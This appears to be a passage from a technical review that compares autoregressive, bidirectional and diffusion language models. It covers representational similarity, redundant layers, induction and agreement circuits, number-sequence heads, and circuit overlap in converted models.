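Studies of published models cover larger networks, but with much less control. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and ELMo on the same text. XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict tokens in many orders. The original ELMo is a recurrent network that combines left-to-right and right-to-left prediction.

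CKA showed fairly high similarity between different models, though less than within a model. Individual neurons rarely had a close match in another model, but a weighted sum of that model's neurons often predicted them well. GPT-2 and BERT therefore seem to encode a good deal of the same information but distribute it differently across their neurons.

Results for one model in the study suggest that the training objective matters. A version of ELMo built from transformer layers was more similar to the recurrent versions and to GPT than to BERT or XLNet. It has the same objective as the recurrent versions, and GPT shares half of that objective, left-to-right prediction. But the models were also trained on different texts, which Wu, Belinkov and colleagues could not control for. Even with random weights, models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, so some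 of the similarity within a family doesn't come from training.

Lower layers were more similar across models than higher ones, probably because they are closer to the input, which is the same for every model. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that the vectors of one word in different sentences became less alike towards the top of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, with almost no similarity left in GPT-2's last layer. GPT-2's decline fits the loss of information about the current token in autoregressive models. BERT's decline is less consistent with token reconstruction, although a word's vectors can vary with context and still identify the word.

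Newer studies train a small predictor, called a probe, on each layer to find where a given kind of information is easiest to extract. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, did this for 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, in five autoregressive and five bidirectional models. The properties followed a broadly similar order in both kinds of model, with frequency easiest to extract from earlier layers and emotional tone from later ones. When the word vectors were averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation between models' orderings was above 0.3 for every pair and rose above 0.7 between models of the same kind.

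The two kinds of model differed more in their top layers. The best layer for a property was in the last fifth of the layers in 0.9 percent of cases for autoregressive models and 7.4 percent for bidirectional ones. This may be because autoregressive models drop information about the current word, but it could also be because of size, since the autoregressive models had 14 to 32 billion parameters and the bidirectional ones all had fewer than 0.6 billion. The method of extracting a word's vector also mattered about as much as the choice of model or architecture.

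Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 models on 13 datasets. They recorded the depth of the best layer for each combination of model, dataset and probing method, with 0 for the bottom of the model and 1 for the top:

| Type of model | Median depth of best layer | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder models, such as T5 | 0.17 | 120 |
| Autoregressive transformers, such as GPT-2 | 0.54 | 48 |
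| Mamba, an autoregressive model without attention | 0.67 | 8 |
| Bidirectional models, such as BERT | 0.73 | 399 |
| Models trained to represent whole sentences | 0.92 | 42 |

The autoregressive transformers' depth of 0.54 could come from the task, because Batra and colleagues tested them only on multiple-choice questions and never tested the BERT-type models on such questions. The gap between 0.54 and 0.73 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the most useful processing happens later in bidirectional models. Batra and colleagues also tested encoder-decoder models on multiple-choice questions, and the median depth ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 depending on how the models had been trained.

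The location of the best layer also depended heavily on the choice of vector. It was in the top third of the model in 67 percent of cases with the CLS token, but in the bottom third in 61 percent of cases with mean pooling. Half of the results for autoregressive transformers are listed under the CLS token, which these models don't normally have. If CLS here refers to the first position, the causal mask kept nearly all of the question out of the vector, and the depth of the best layer would mean little.

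### Redundant early layers in LLaDA

LLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B are closer in size than the models in these studies. Goel and colleagues, whose comparison linked Dream to its parent Qwen2.5, measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in adjacent layers. This measure is valid here because a model's layers share the same coordinates.

In LLaDA, similarity stays above 0.95 throughout layers 1 to 13, so each of these layers changes the direction of the vectors very little. The later layers change it more, especially the last eight. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau, and their similarity dips between layers 2 and 6.

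LLaDA's vectors also differed little from one token to the next in the early layers, while those of Qwen2.5 and Dream differed substantially at every depth. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LLaDA's early layers represent the text as a whole. Blanks could explain part of the similarity, since they all start from the same vector, but Dream also starts from blanks and didn't show this pattern.

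Very large activations could inflate these cosines. If one dimension holds 96 percent of a vector's squared length and stays the same, the cosine will be about 0.96 even if every other dimension changes completely. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports smooth changes between LLaDA's layers. The cosines were high in both the base and the instruction-trained version, and a separate analysis with linear CKA agreed with them. But CKA is also sensitive to dimensions with very large activations, so this agreement doesn't rule out inflation.

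A better test is to remove layers and measure the damage. Goel and colleagues skipped the layers with the highest similarity to their neighbours, but never two in a row. The vectors passed unchanged to the next layer. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, averaged over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct | Dream Instruct | Dream base |
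|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

LLaDA could skip six of its 32 layers with little loss in performance, while Qwen2.5 and Dream, which have 28 layers, failed almost completely. On HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA kept 83 percent of its accuracy after skipping the six selected layers, but only 36 percent after skipping six random ones. So the high cosines in the early layers do seem to indicate redundancy.

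It is less clear that the diffusion objective causes this redundancy. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training text, depth and instruction training, and Goel and colleagues had no second diffusion model of this size trained from scratch to compare. Dream didn't develop the plateau, so diffusion training isn't enough to produce one when a model starts from autoregressive weights.

Goel and colleagues also suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipping layers than Qwen2.5. Their evidence is a comparison of the base version of Dream with the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5. The instruction-trained version of Dream did no better than Qwen2.5.

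Similarity between adjacent layers also does not measure similarity between models. Two models could change their vectors by the same amount at every layer and still have unrelated vectors. The match between the profiles of Dream and Qwen2.5 is more meaningful because Dream inherited Qwen2.5's weights, but comparing their activations directly would give stronger evidence.

### What remains after the objective changes

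Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 suggests that an earlier training objective can have lasting effects. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) tested this with a 22-layer French bidirectional model. One copy trained autoregressively, with a causal mask, on 10 billion tokens of mostly medical text, then went back to filling in blanks for 1 billion tokens. A control copy filled in blanks throughout. Both copies ended up bidirectional and had the same amount of additional training.

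The CKA between the two copies averaged about 0.44 across all layers, compared with 0.50 between two control runs with different seeds, so the overall effect was modest. It was concentrated in the lowest eight layers, where the distance (1 − CKA) between the copies was 5 to 44 times as large as between the control runs. In the middle and upper layers, the two distances were about equal. Up to 8 billion more tokens of masked training hardly changed the average distance between the copies.

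A ratio can be large only because the seeds make almost no difference in those layers, but an experiment that kept some layers fixed also suggested that the lower layers matter. The autoregressive phase raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. When Touchent and de la Clergerie kept the lowest eight layers fixed during that phase, the score was only 59.3, compared with 61.2 when they fixed layers 8 to 14 instead.

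These results are consistent with the finding that lower layers are the most similar across published models, because lower layers can be similar in absolute terms and still differ more between objectives than between seeds. A denser training signal, rather than the direction of prediction, could explain some or all of the effect, since the autoregressive phase trained the model to predict every token, while the control predicted only 30 percent of them.

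Autoregressive representations can also be useful to a diffusion model. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, converted autoregressive Qwen3 models into masked diffusion models while keeping their activations close to those of the originals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(1-\cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{new}},\,h_\ell^{\text{old}}\right)\right)$$

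Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h_\ell$ is a token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term, which is averaged over all tokens. The original model receives the complete text, while the new model receives the text with blanks.

Peng and colleagues measured the share of HumanEval problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The extra term raised this share from 24.9 to 31.0 percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1 to 40.5 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Doubling $\lambda$ from its best value lowered the smaller model's result to 29.3 percent, so staying too close to the original also reduces the gain.

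The benefit depended on which layers were matched. For the smaller model, matching only the lower third gave 25.0 percent, almost the same as no matching, while matching only the middle third gave 31.1 percent and only the upper third 31.7 percent. Together with the French results, this suggests that the lower layers may need to change most when a model switches objective, although the evidence here comes from a single programming test.

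In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the new model started from the original's weights, and its training rewarded it for staying similar to the original. The experiment is therefore not evidence that independent models converge, and it supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that linguistic representations are universal regardless of the order in which a model generates text. Training the new model to match the original's vectors may also help it learn to fill in blanks, because the original's vector at a blank contains information about the hidden token.

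Peng and colleagues trained a version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the token vectors and all MLP blocks fixed. It did slightly better on HumanEval than the version in which everything could change. This is the better evidence for reuse, because it shows that MLPs trained for next-token prediction can work unchanged in a diffusion model, at least for writing code.

### The Ettin pairs

Researchers need models like the Ettin pairs to isolate the effect of the training objective in models that don't share weights. Weller and colleagues trained these pairs at six sizes, with 7 to 28 layers. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers and attention heads, the same width and the same tokenizer. This avoids several problems with comparing GPT-2 and DistilBERT. Each layer has an obvious counterpart at the same depth, both models split every word into the same tokens, and neither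 model has an advantage from better or more recent training text.

Weller and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of each model every 8.5 billion training tokens, 236 times in all, and published the order of the training data. Researchers could use these checkpoints to check whether the two models' internals start out similar and later diverge, or differ from early on. They could also test whether a change in similarity coincides with learning a particular task.

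The suite also includes converted models, so a researcher could compare bidirectional, autoregressive and converted models of the same size with known training text. This would be a better-controlled version of the comparison between LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream.

Weller and colleagues compared the pairs' outputs, not their internals. They found, for example, that the bidirectional models predicted gender-neutral pronouns more often than the autoregressive ones, although both were trained on the same text. None of the layer-wise studies described above used these pairs.

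Even these pairs can't separate the effects of attention from those of the training objective, because both change together. Separating them would take a third model, such as one that has a causal mask but is trained to fill in blanks. Equal amounts of text also don't mean equal training, since the bidirectional models predicted only 30 percent of the tokens, and 15 percent in the final phase.

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a smaller pair of models, one of each kind, on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended at step 20,000. Differences between their internals at the same step would therefore reflect both their training objectives and their different stages of learning. With the Ettin checkpoints, researchers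 could instead match models by their performance on a task.

The suite also has only one model of each kind at each size, so it provides no ceiling for similarity scores. The way to get a ceiling with the least compute would be to train a second copy of the smallest models with a different seed.

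## Circuits for copying, agreement and number sequences in each kind of model

Comparisons of whole layers can't identify the components that carry out a particular task. Researchers have looked for these components in both kinds of model for three tasks: copying from repeated text, making verbs agree with their subjects, and continuing number sequences. The copying study is the best controlled, because its models differ only in attention mask and training objective. The other two studies compared published models that also differ in size, depth or training text. A fourth study traced circuits in diffusion models made from autoregressive ones, which gives some idea of how much of their circuitry even related models share.

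### Induction heads in autoregressive models

A language model can pick up a pattern from a single example. If the name "Ada Quill" appears early in a text, a later "Ada" makes "Quill" much more likely, even if the name never occurred in training. Attention heads called induction heads do this copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as heads that, when a sequence of random tokens is repeated, raise the probability of the token that came next the first time. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so the model has to rely on the repetition.

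An induction head needs help from a head in an earlier layer. Suppose an autoregressive model receives the tokens A B C D E A B and should continue with C:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The vector at C now also contains the information that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position, from the token B. The query matches the key at C, because C's vector contains B as the previous token.
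3. The induction head copies C to the last position and raises its logit.

The circuit needs at least two layers because the match in step 2 depends on the output of step 1. It forms abruptly during training, at the same time as the model's ability to learn from its prompt sharply improves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs. Such models also have many induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) used repeated random sequences of 128 tokens and counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

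### The bidirectional induction circuit

A masked diffusion model can't use this circuit unchanged, because the vector of a blank gives the induction head nothing to search for. Catruna and Radoi found that their small diffusion models solve this with two kinds of head in the first layer. Previous-token heads copy information from the left neighbour, and next-token heads copy it from the right neighbour. The table compares the two circuits, with the diffusion model filling the blank in A B C D E A B _ D E:

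| | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the prediction | The second B | The blank |
| First layer | Adds "B came before" to C | Adds "B comes before" and "D comes after" to both C and the blank |
| Query in the second layer | Comes from the token B itself | Comes from the neighbour information at the blank |
| Match | "B came before" at C | The same neighbour information at C |
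| Output | Raises the logit of C | Raises the logit of C |

Each induction head in the diffusion models relies mainly on the tokens on one side. Some heads match the left neighbours of the blank with those of the source token, and others match the right neighbours. The circuit works equally well when the complete copy comes after the blank, which is impossible for an autoregressive model.

Catruna and Radoi trained each model with three random seeds. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much the repetition helped:

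$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\left[\log p(x_i \mid \text{repeated text}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{unrepeated text})\right]$$

Here $B$ is the set of tested positions. The unit is the nat, so a score of $s$ means that repetition typically multiplies the right token's probability by $e^s$. Models with one layer stayed near zero. The deeper models of both kinds went from almost no copying to strong copying after about 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and the diffusion models did so earlier. The main results for two layers were:

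| Model and test | Score in nats | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, source before the blank | 4.13 | 62 times |
| Diffusion, source after the blank | 4.07 | 59 times |
| Autoregressive | 3.46 | 32 times |
| Diffusion, only left neighbours visible | 2.23 | 9 times |
| Diffusion, neighbours on both sides visible | 4.39 | 81 times |

For the last two rows, Catruna and Radoi controlled which of the four tokens on each side of the blank were visible. They added blanks farther away to keep the total number equal. With only the left neighbours visible, the diffusion model copied less well than the autoregressive model. With both sides visible, its score was close to the sum of its two one-sided scores. The diffusion model's advantage therefore comes from having clues on both sides, not from using the left-hand clues better.

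### Evidence from ablations and conflicting clues

Catruna and Radoi then ablated individual heads in six diffusion models, three with two layers and three with three layers. The models omitted the usual rescaling steps, which makes each head's contribution easier to separate. Every model had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head. The intact models scored between 3.5 and 4.7 nats. Ablating the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3 nats, and ablating the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. The two drops can add up to more than the intact score because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

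The second layer of each model had four or five clear induction heads. At the blank, these heads gave 25 to 70 percent of their attention to the source token, compared with about 3 percent for the next-best head. The two-stage arrangement stayed the same across training runs, although the positions of the heads within a layer changed.

To check that the left and right clues work separately, the researchers built prompts in which the two clues point to different answers. The blank stands between X and Y. Earlier in the text, A appears after X but not before Y, and B appears before Y but not after X. The models gave A and B almost equal probability, with A at most about 1.4 times as likely as B. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the next-token head shifted it towards A, so either clue can steer the prediction without the other.

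The circuit also uses tokens two places away. The score was 2.28 nats when only the immediate neighbours matched the source, and 4.29 when two tokens on each side matched. Longer matches added almost nothing. But the heads that attend two places away are weaker, and ablating one of them lowered the score by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

The two kinds of model use broadly the same algorithm. They attach information about neighbours to each token, search for a match and copy the result. Their circuits overlap only partly, because the diffusion model also has next-token heads and uses neighbour information to build the query as well as the key. A one-by-one comparison of components would yield no good autoregressive counterpart for a next-token head, since the causal mask blocks attention to the next token. However, Catruna and Radoi located heads only in the diffusion models and relied on earlier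 research for the autoregressive circuit, so they didn't directly compare the heads of their matched pairs.

The diffusion models also compute the share of the text that is blank, which would be useless to an autoregressive model. After the first attention layer, a linear probe could estimate this share from the vector at a single position, explaining 82 to 91 percent of its variance. The models also use this information. Adding distant blanks without changing the text near the tested position made the prediction there less certain. Copying only the blank-share information from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one reproduced about 40 percent of this effect on average, with a range of 13 to 88 percent. A similarity measure that covers whole layers would include this information, even though it isn't part of the copying circuit.

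### Copying in full-size protein models

The models in this study were tiny, had no MLPs and copied random tokens. Evidence from larger bidirectional models comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied two masked language models trained on proteins, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million). The tokens are amino acids, and many natural proteins contain a repeated segment. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy of the segment. Both models filled it in correctly at least 99 percent of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79 percent of the time when up to half of the amino acids differed.

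The circuit for imperfect copies in ESM-3 consistently included 149 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. Of these, 99 attended to positions a fixed distance to the left or right, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the remaining few were induction heads. The fixed-distance heads affected the output mostly through other components. The induction heads, in the middle layers, were the first to promote the right answer directly, and MLPs in the later layers refined it.

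This is the same two-stage arrangement as in the small diffusion models, so it doesn't depend on a model being tiny or lacking MLPs. But the protein models also have components with no obvious equivalent in language, such as neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues didn't train autoregressive versions for comparison, and none of these studies has traced the bidirectional circuit in a full-size model of ordinary text.

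### Subject-verb agreement

Two older studies looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. In "The doctor near the cars observes it", the verb has to agree with "doctor", although "cars" is closer. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) studied mainly GPT-2. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) applied the same method to both kinds of model, mainly comparing the autoregressive XGLM with the bidirectional multilingual BERT.

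The method resembles activation patching. The researchers run the model on a prompt with a singular subject and calculate the ratio of the wrong verb form to the right one:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe} \mid \text{The doctor near the cars})}{p(\text{observes} \mid \text{The doctor near the cars})}$$

They then give one neuron $z$ the activation it has when the subject is "doctors", leave the other neurons alone and calculate the ratio again. The neuron's effect is the average relative change:

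$$\text{effect}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{z\ \text{swapped}}}{y} - 1\right]$$

An effect of 1 means the ratio doubled, so the neuron carries information about the subject's number, and that information influences the verb. An effect near zero means the neuron makes little difference by itself.

In GPT-2, the pattern of neuron effects across layers depended on whether any words separated the subject from the verb. When the two were adjacent, the strongest neurons' effects kept rising towards the top layers. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of two separate mechanisms. XLNet showed only the pattern with the upper-middle peak, and Finlayson and colleagues suggested that training on many word orders had prevented it from forming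 a special mechanism for adjacent words.

Mueller and colleagues found different patterns across layers for neighbouring and separated words in every model they tested, including XGLM, multilingual BERT and a separate BERT-type model for each of five languages. A bidirectional model can develop the same division as GPT-2, so access to text on both sides doesn't explain why XLNet lacks it. But a pattern across layers is weak evidence of a shared circuit. Two models could use number information at similar depths but process it differently, and Mueller and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two patterns reflect two mechanisms or one mechanism with two ways of using its result.

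### Which neurons handle agreement

The models differed more in how they reused neurons. Mueller and colleagues listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and sentence type, and counted how many appeared on more than one list. Within English, both XGLM and multilingual BERT reused many neurons across sentence types. Hardly any of these neurons were important for common word pairs such as "police officer", so they seem to be specific to agreement.

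XGLM's lists of agreement neurons overlapped across languages more than chance would predict for every sentence type. Multilingual BERT's did so only for some sentences in which other words separated the subject from the verb. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons were specific to one language, but multilingual BERT shared almost none across languages. XGLM also has about five times as many parameters (564 million against 110 million) and twice as many layers, so size and depth could also explain the difference, along with the attention mask and training objective.

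Masked models also seemed to concentrate agreement in fewer neurons. The researchers swapped neurons in groups, starting with those that had the largest effects, and recorded the share of the model's neurons at which the combined effect peaked. For sentences with the verb directly after the subject, the results were:

| Language | Single-language BERT-type model | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
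| English | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% |
| French | 10.6% | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| German | 8.7% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Dutch | 5.8% | 2.9% | 37.5% |

GPT-2's effect in English peaked at 25.0 percent. French is an exception, since multilingual BERT needed more of its neurons than XGLM did. The figures for XGLM also vary by more than a factor of two between languages, so they are too inconsistent to estimate the difference between the two kinds of model precisely.

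Swapping all of multilingual BERT's neurons at once, which is equivalent to changing the subject from "doctor" to "doctors", on average hardly changed the model's preference between singular and plural verb forms. Swapping only the best-chosen neurons gave a combined effect of about 340. The full swap had so little effect because many other neurons weakly favoured the wrong form, and together they cancelled out the ones that favoured the right form. Mueller and colleagues concluded that tests of outputs probably underestimate how sensitive masked models are to grammar.

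The figure of 340 may be misleading. It is an average of ratios, which a few sentences with extreme values can dominate. The experiment also combined some activations from a singular sentence with others from a plural one. The model never produces this mixture itself, so the intact model may not rely on these neurons.

A bidirectional model that performs poorly on a task may still contain many of the parts needed for it. This matters for number sequences, on which BERT does much worse than GPT-2.

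### GPT-2's circuit for number sequences

Using number sequences with filler words between the numerals, Haskins and Adams identified four attention heads in GPT-2 with distinct roles, counting layers from 0:

- A similar-member head in layer 1 links tokens to earlier mentions of the same token and numerals to the previous numeral.
- A numeral-detection head in layer 4 links each numeral to the ones before it, which separates the sequence from the filler words.
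- A numeral-mover head in layer 7 carries information about the numerals to the final position.
- A successor head in layer 9 attends from the final position to the last numeral and helps produce the next one.

MLPs 9 and 10 then help turn the last numeral into the next one. MLP 8 hinders the task by favouring the last numeral, and ablating it improved the logit difference slightly.

In one of several tests of these roles, the researchers converted the successor head's output directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The correct numeral was among the head's top five tokens in 87 percent of examples, compared with about 3 percent for the average head. The last numeral in the input was also in the top five 59 percent of the time, so the head copies numerals as well as incrementing them.

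They also trained linear probes on each layer. A probe could identify each numeral at its own position with about 73 percent accuracy in layer 5 and perfectly from layer 6 onward. At the final position, accuracy on the whole sequence rose from 8 percent in layer 5 to 41 percent in layer 6 and 70 percent in layer 7. Accuracy on the next numeral rose from 29 percent in layer 7 to 75 percent in layer 8 and 94 percent in layer 9.

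These figures broadly fit the proposed order of detecting, moving and counting. But two of the rises began one layer before the head that is supposed to cause them, so other components must contribute. The probe for the next numeral is also hard to interpret. In sequences that go up by one, a probe that can recognise "3" can learn to label it "4", even if the model hasn't yet computed the successor.

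The name "similar-member head" comes from earlier research, and the probe results don't fully support it. Probes identified the previous numeral more accurately from this head's output than from the output of heads in neighbouring layers, although accuracy was only 18 percent. A probe for whether a token had occurred before was only 57 percent accurate in that layer, close to guessing. Haskins and Adams therefore think the head mainly encodes the previous numeral.

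### The corresponding heads in BERT and DistilBERT

The study of the BERT models was shorter and covered only a few heads and MLPs. The table compares them with GPT-2. The percentages are the change in each model's own logit difference after ablating the head:

| Role | GPT-2 | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar member | Layer 1, head 5 (−28%) | Layer 1, head 11 (no figure) | None found |
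| Numeral detection | Layer 4, head 4 (−33%) | Layer 4, head 2 (−7%) | Layer 1, head 9 (−100%) |
| Numeral mover | Layer 7, head 11 (−42%) | Layer 4, head 0 (−11%) | Layer 0, head 0 (−44%) |
| Successor | Layer 9, head 1 (−35%) | None reported | None reported |

Three of GPT-2's four roles have a reported counterpart in BERT, and two of these are in the same layer as in GPT-2. Judging by the details, the two independently trained models seem to agree less than these counts imply.

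BERT's heads matter much less to the task than GPT-2's. The logit difference on these prompts was 6.11 in GPT-2 and 1.17 in BERT, so the same percentage represents a much smaller change in BERT. Ablating the numeral-detection head lowered the logit difference by about 2.0 in GPT-2 and about 0.08 in BERT. BERT's numeral-detection and numeral-mover heads both fall well short of the 20 percent threshold for GPT-2's circuit.

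The order of the heads also differs. In GPT-2, the mover head comes three layers after the detection head, so it can use the detection head's output. In BERT, both heads are in layer 4 and work in parallel on the same input, so the mover can't use the detection head's output. In DistilBERT, the mover comes one layer before the detection head. The two heads may still have the roles that Haskins and Adams give them, but they can't work in the same order as in GPT-2.

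The mover heads also attend to different tokens. In BERT and DistilBERT, they attend from the final position mainly to the tokens on either side of each numeral rather than the numeral itself. BERT's mover heads could still copy the numeral this way, because earlier layers may have spread information about it to its neighbours. The pattern is harder to explain in DistilBERT, whose mover is in the first layer, where a filler word's vector does not yet contain information about the numeral next to it. This head may be identifying the structure of the prompt instead of moving numerals.

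The researchers assigned the roles in BERT mostly from attention patterns. They didn't report patching and probing tests for BERT like those they used to check the roles in GPT-2. A shared name such as "similar member" may therefore cover different functions in the two models, especially as the probes cast doubt on that name even in GPT-2.

It is also hard to tell why BERT's list has no successor head. BERT might have one that the shorter study didn't cover, or its MLPs might do the counting. Ablating MLPs had the largest effects in BERT, lowering the logit difference by 84 percent for MLP 6 and 77 percent for MLP 11, but Haskins and Adams didn't determine what either one computes. BERT might also lack a clear counting step because it is weak at the task. Haskins and Adams found its components noisier and less specialised than GPT-2's, and linked this to its poor performance.

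Indirect object identification would make a fairer comparison. On that task, BERT had a logit difference of 5.27, DistilBERT 3.69 and GPT-2 3.26. The researchers traced the heads for this task in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 but not in the BERT models. GPT-2's circuit includes a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. If the copying results carry over to larger language models, BERT's circuit should contain similar heads as well as next-token heads.

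### Circuits in converted models

Models made from one another should be the easiest place to find shared circuits. On examples that both models in a pair had solved, Kong and colleagues estimated the importance of every edge in each model and kept the 1,000 most important for each task. They measured the overlap between the two sets with Jaccard similarity. They also calculated how deep in the model the important computation takes place:

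$$\text{average depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the total importance of the components in layer $\ell$. The table adds the number of shared edges, which follows from the overlap because both sets have 1,000 edges:

| Task | Pair | Overlap | Shared edges | Depth, autoregressive | Depth, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
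| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

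A model can share less than a tenth of its top edges with the model it was built from. On Countdown, Dream and Qwen2.5 shared only 16 of their top 1,000 edges. Chance is unlikely to explain this overlap, because models of this size have hundreds of thousands of edges, and two random sets of 1,000 would share only a few.

The changes in depth are more consistent than the overlaps in edges. In both pairs, computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier on the two tasks where context on both sides matters, according to the entropy-gap test. It moved 4 to 6 layers earlier on greater-than, and slightly later on indirect object identification. The overlaps don't follow this division. Dream shared more edges with Qwen2.5 on semantic infilling than on indirect object identification, although its computation moved much further on infilling.

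Two models with low overlap can still share important parts. On indirect object identification, ablating the edges that both models shared reduced accuracy to 28 percent, while ablating an equal number of unshared edges left it at 92 percent. Accuracy on this task therefore seems to depend heavily on the inherited edges, even though about two thirds of Dream's top edges weren't among Qwen2.5's. On Countdown, ablating the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91 to 35 percent, while ablating random components or later layers left it at 89 percent. This supports the conclusion that the early layers contribute to the task.

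### How far the overlap figures depend on the method

The overlaps depend heavily on how they are measured. When Kong and colleagues corrupted the indirect object identification prompts differently, by exchanging the roles of the two names, the overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream rose from 0.193 to 0.390. On the greater-than task, the overlap fell from 0.290 to 0.168 when Dream generated its answer in four steps instead of two.

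The direction of the depth changes was more stable, but their size is uncertain in at least one case. For semantic infilling, Dream's average depth was 3.8 in the main analysis, which used three generation steps, and about 10.6 in a separate test with two or four steps. Both figures are below Qwen2.5's 13.7, but the shift is about 10 layers by the first measurement and only about 3 by the second.

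Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found similar problems within single autoregressive models, using circuits made up of attention heads and MLPs. The circuits that two methods of estimating importance found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. With one of these methods, which Kong and colleagues also used, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Ablating the circuit this method found for a task reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Many of the shared components were MLPs that the model seems to need for almost everything.

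A low overlap between two models may therefore come from the choice of method, but Kong and colleagues used one method throughout, so a difference in method can't explain their low figures. General-purpose components could account for some of their higher figures. On greater-than, the 100 most important components of Qwen2.5 and Dream had an overlap of 0.52, slightly less than Li and Subramani found between different tasks in one model. On indirect object identification, the overlap was 0.11, not far above the 0.07 that random choices from Qwen2.5's 812 heads and MLPs would give.

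Conversion also made individual components less specialised. Kong and colleagues translated each important component's output into vocabulary scores. On indirect object identification, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 had a few heads that strongly favoured people's names. DiffuLLaMA kept some name-related heads, but their preferences were weaker. Dream's leading components often favoured other proper nouns. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 had an MLP that strongly favoured particular digits, while several of Dream's components responded moderately to many digits.

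This resembles the less specialised components that Haskins and Adams found in BERT. It seems to conflict with the agreement study, in which masked models usually concentrated the task in a smaller share of their neurons than autoregressive models did. But the measurements are quite different, and a component can favour many tokens in its output even if its effect on the task comes from a few neurons. The studies also used different tasks and models, so they don't establish whether bidirectional models are generally more or less specialised.

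## Comparisons between transformers and other architectures, and between model families

Language models can differ in many ways besides the direction of attention. Some autoregressive models have no attention at all, and others are causal transformers that different developers trained on different text. Comparisons of such models help to show how much dissimilarity is normal between independent models. In most of these comparisons, the models are more similar in their features and the broad steps of their algorithms than in which layers and heads carry out those steps.

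### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

Mamba is an autoregressive language model built from state-space layers instead of attention. Attention lets a transformer go back to any earlier token directly. A Mamba layer compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. $F_a$ determines how much of the old state remains, and $F_b$ determines what the layer adds. The input $c_i$ comes from a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it.

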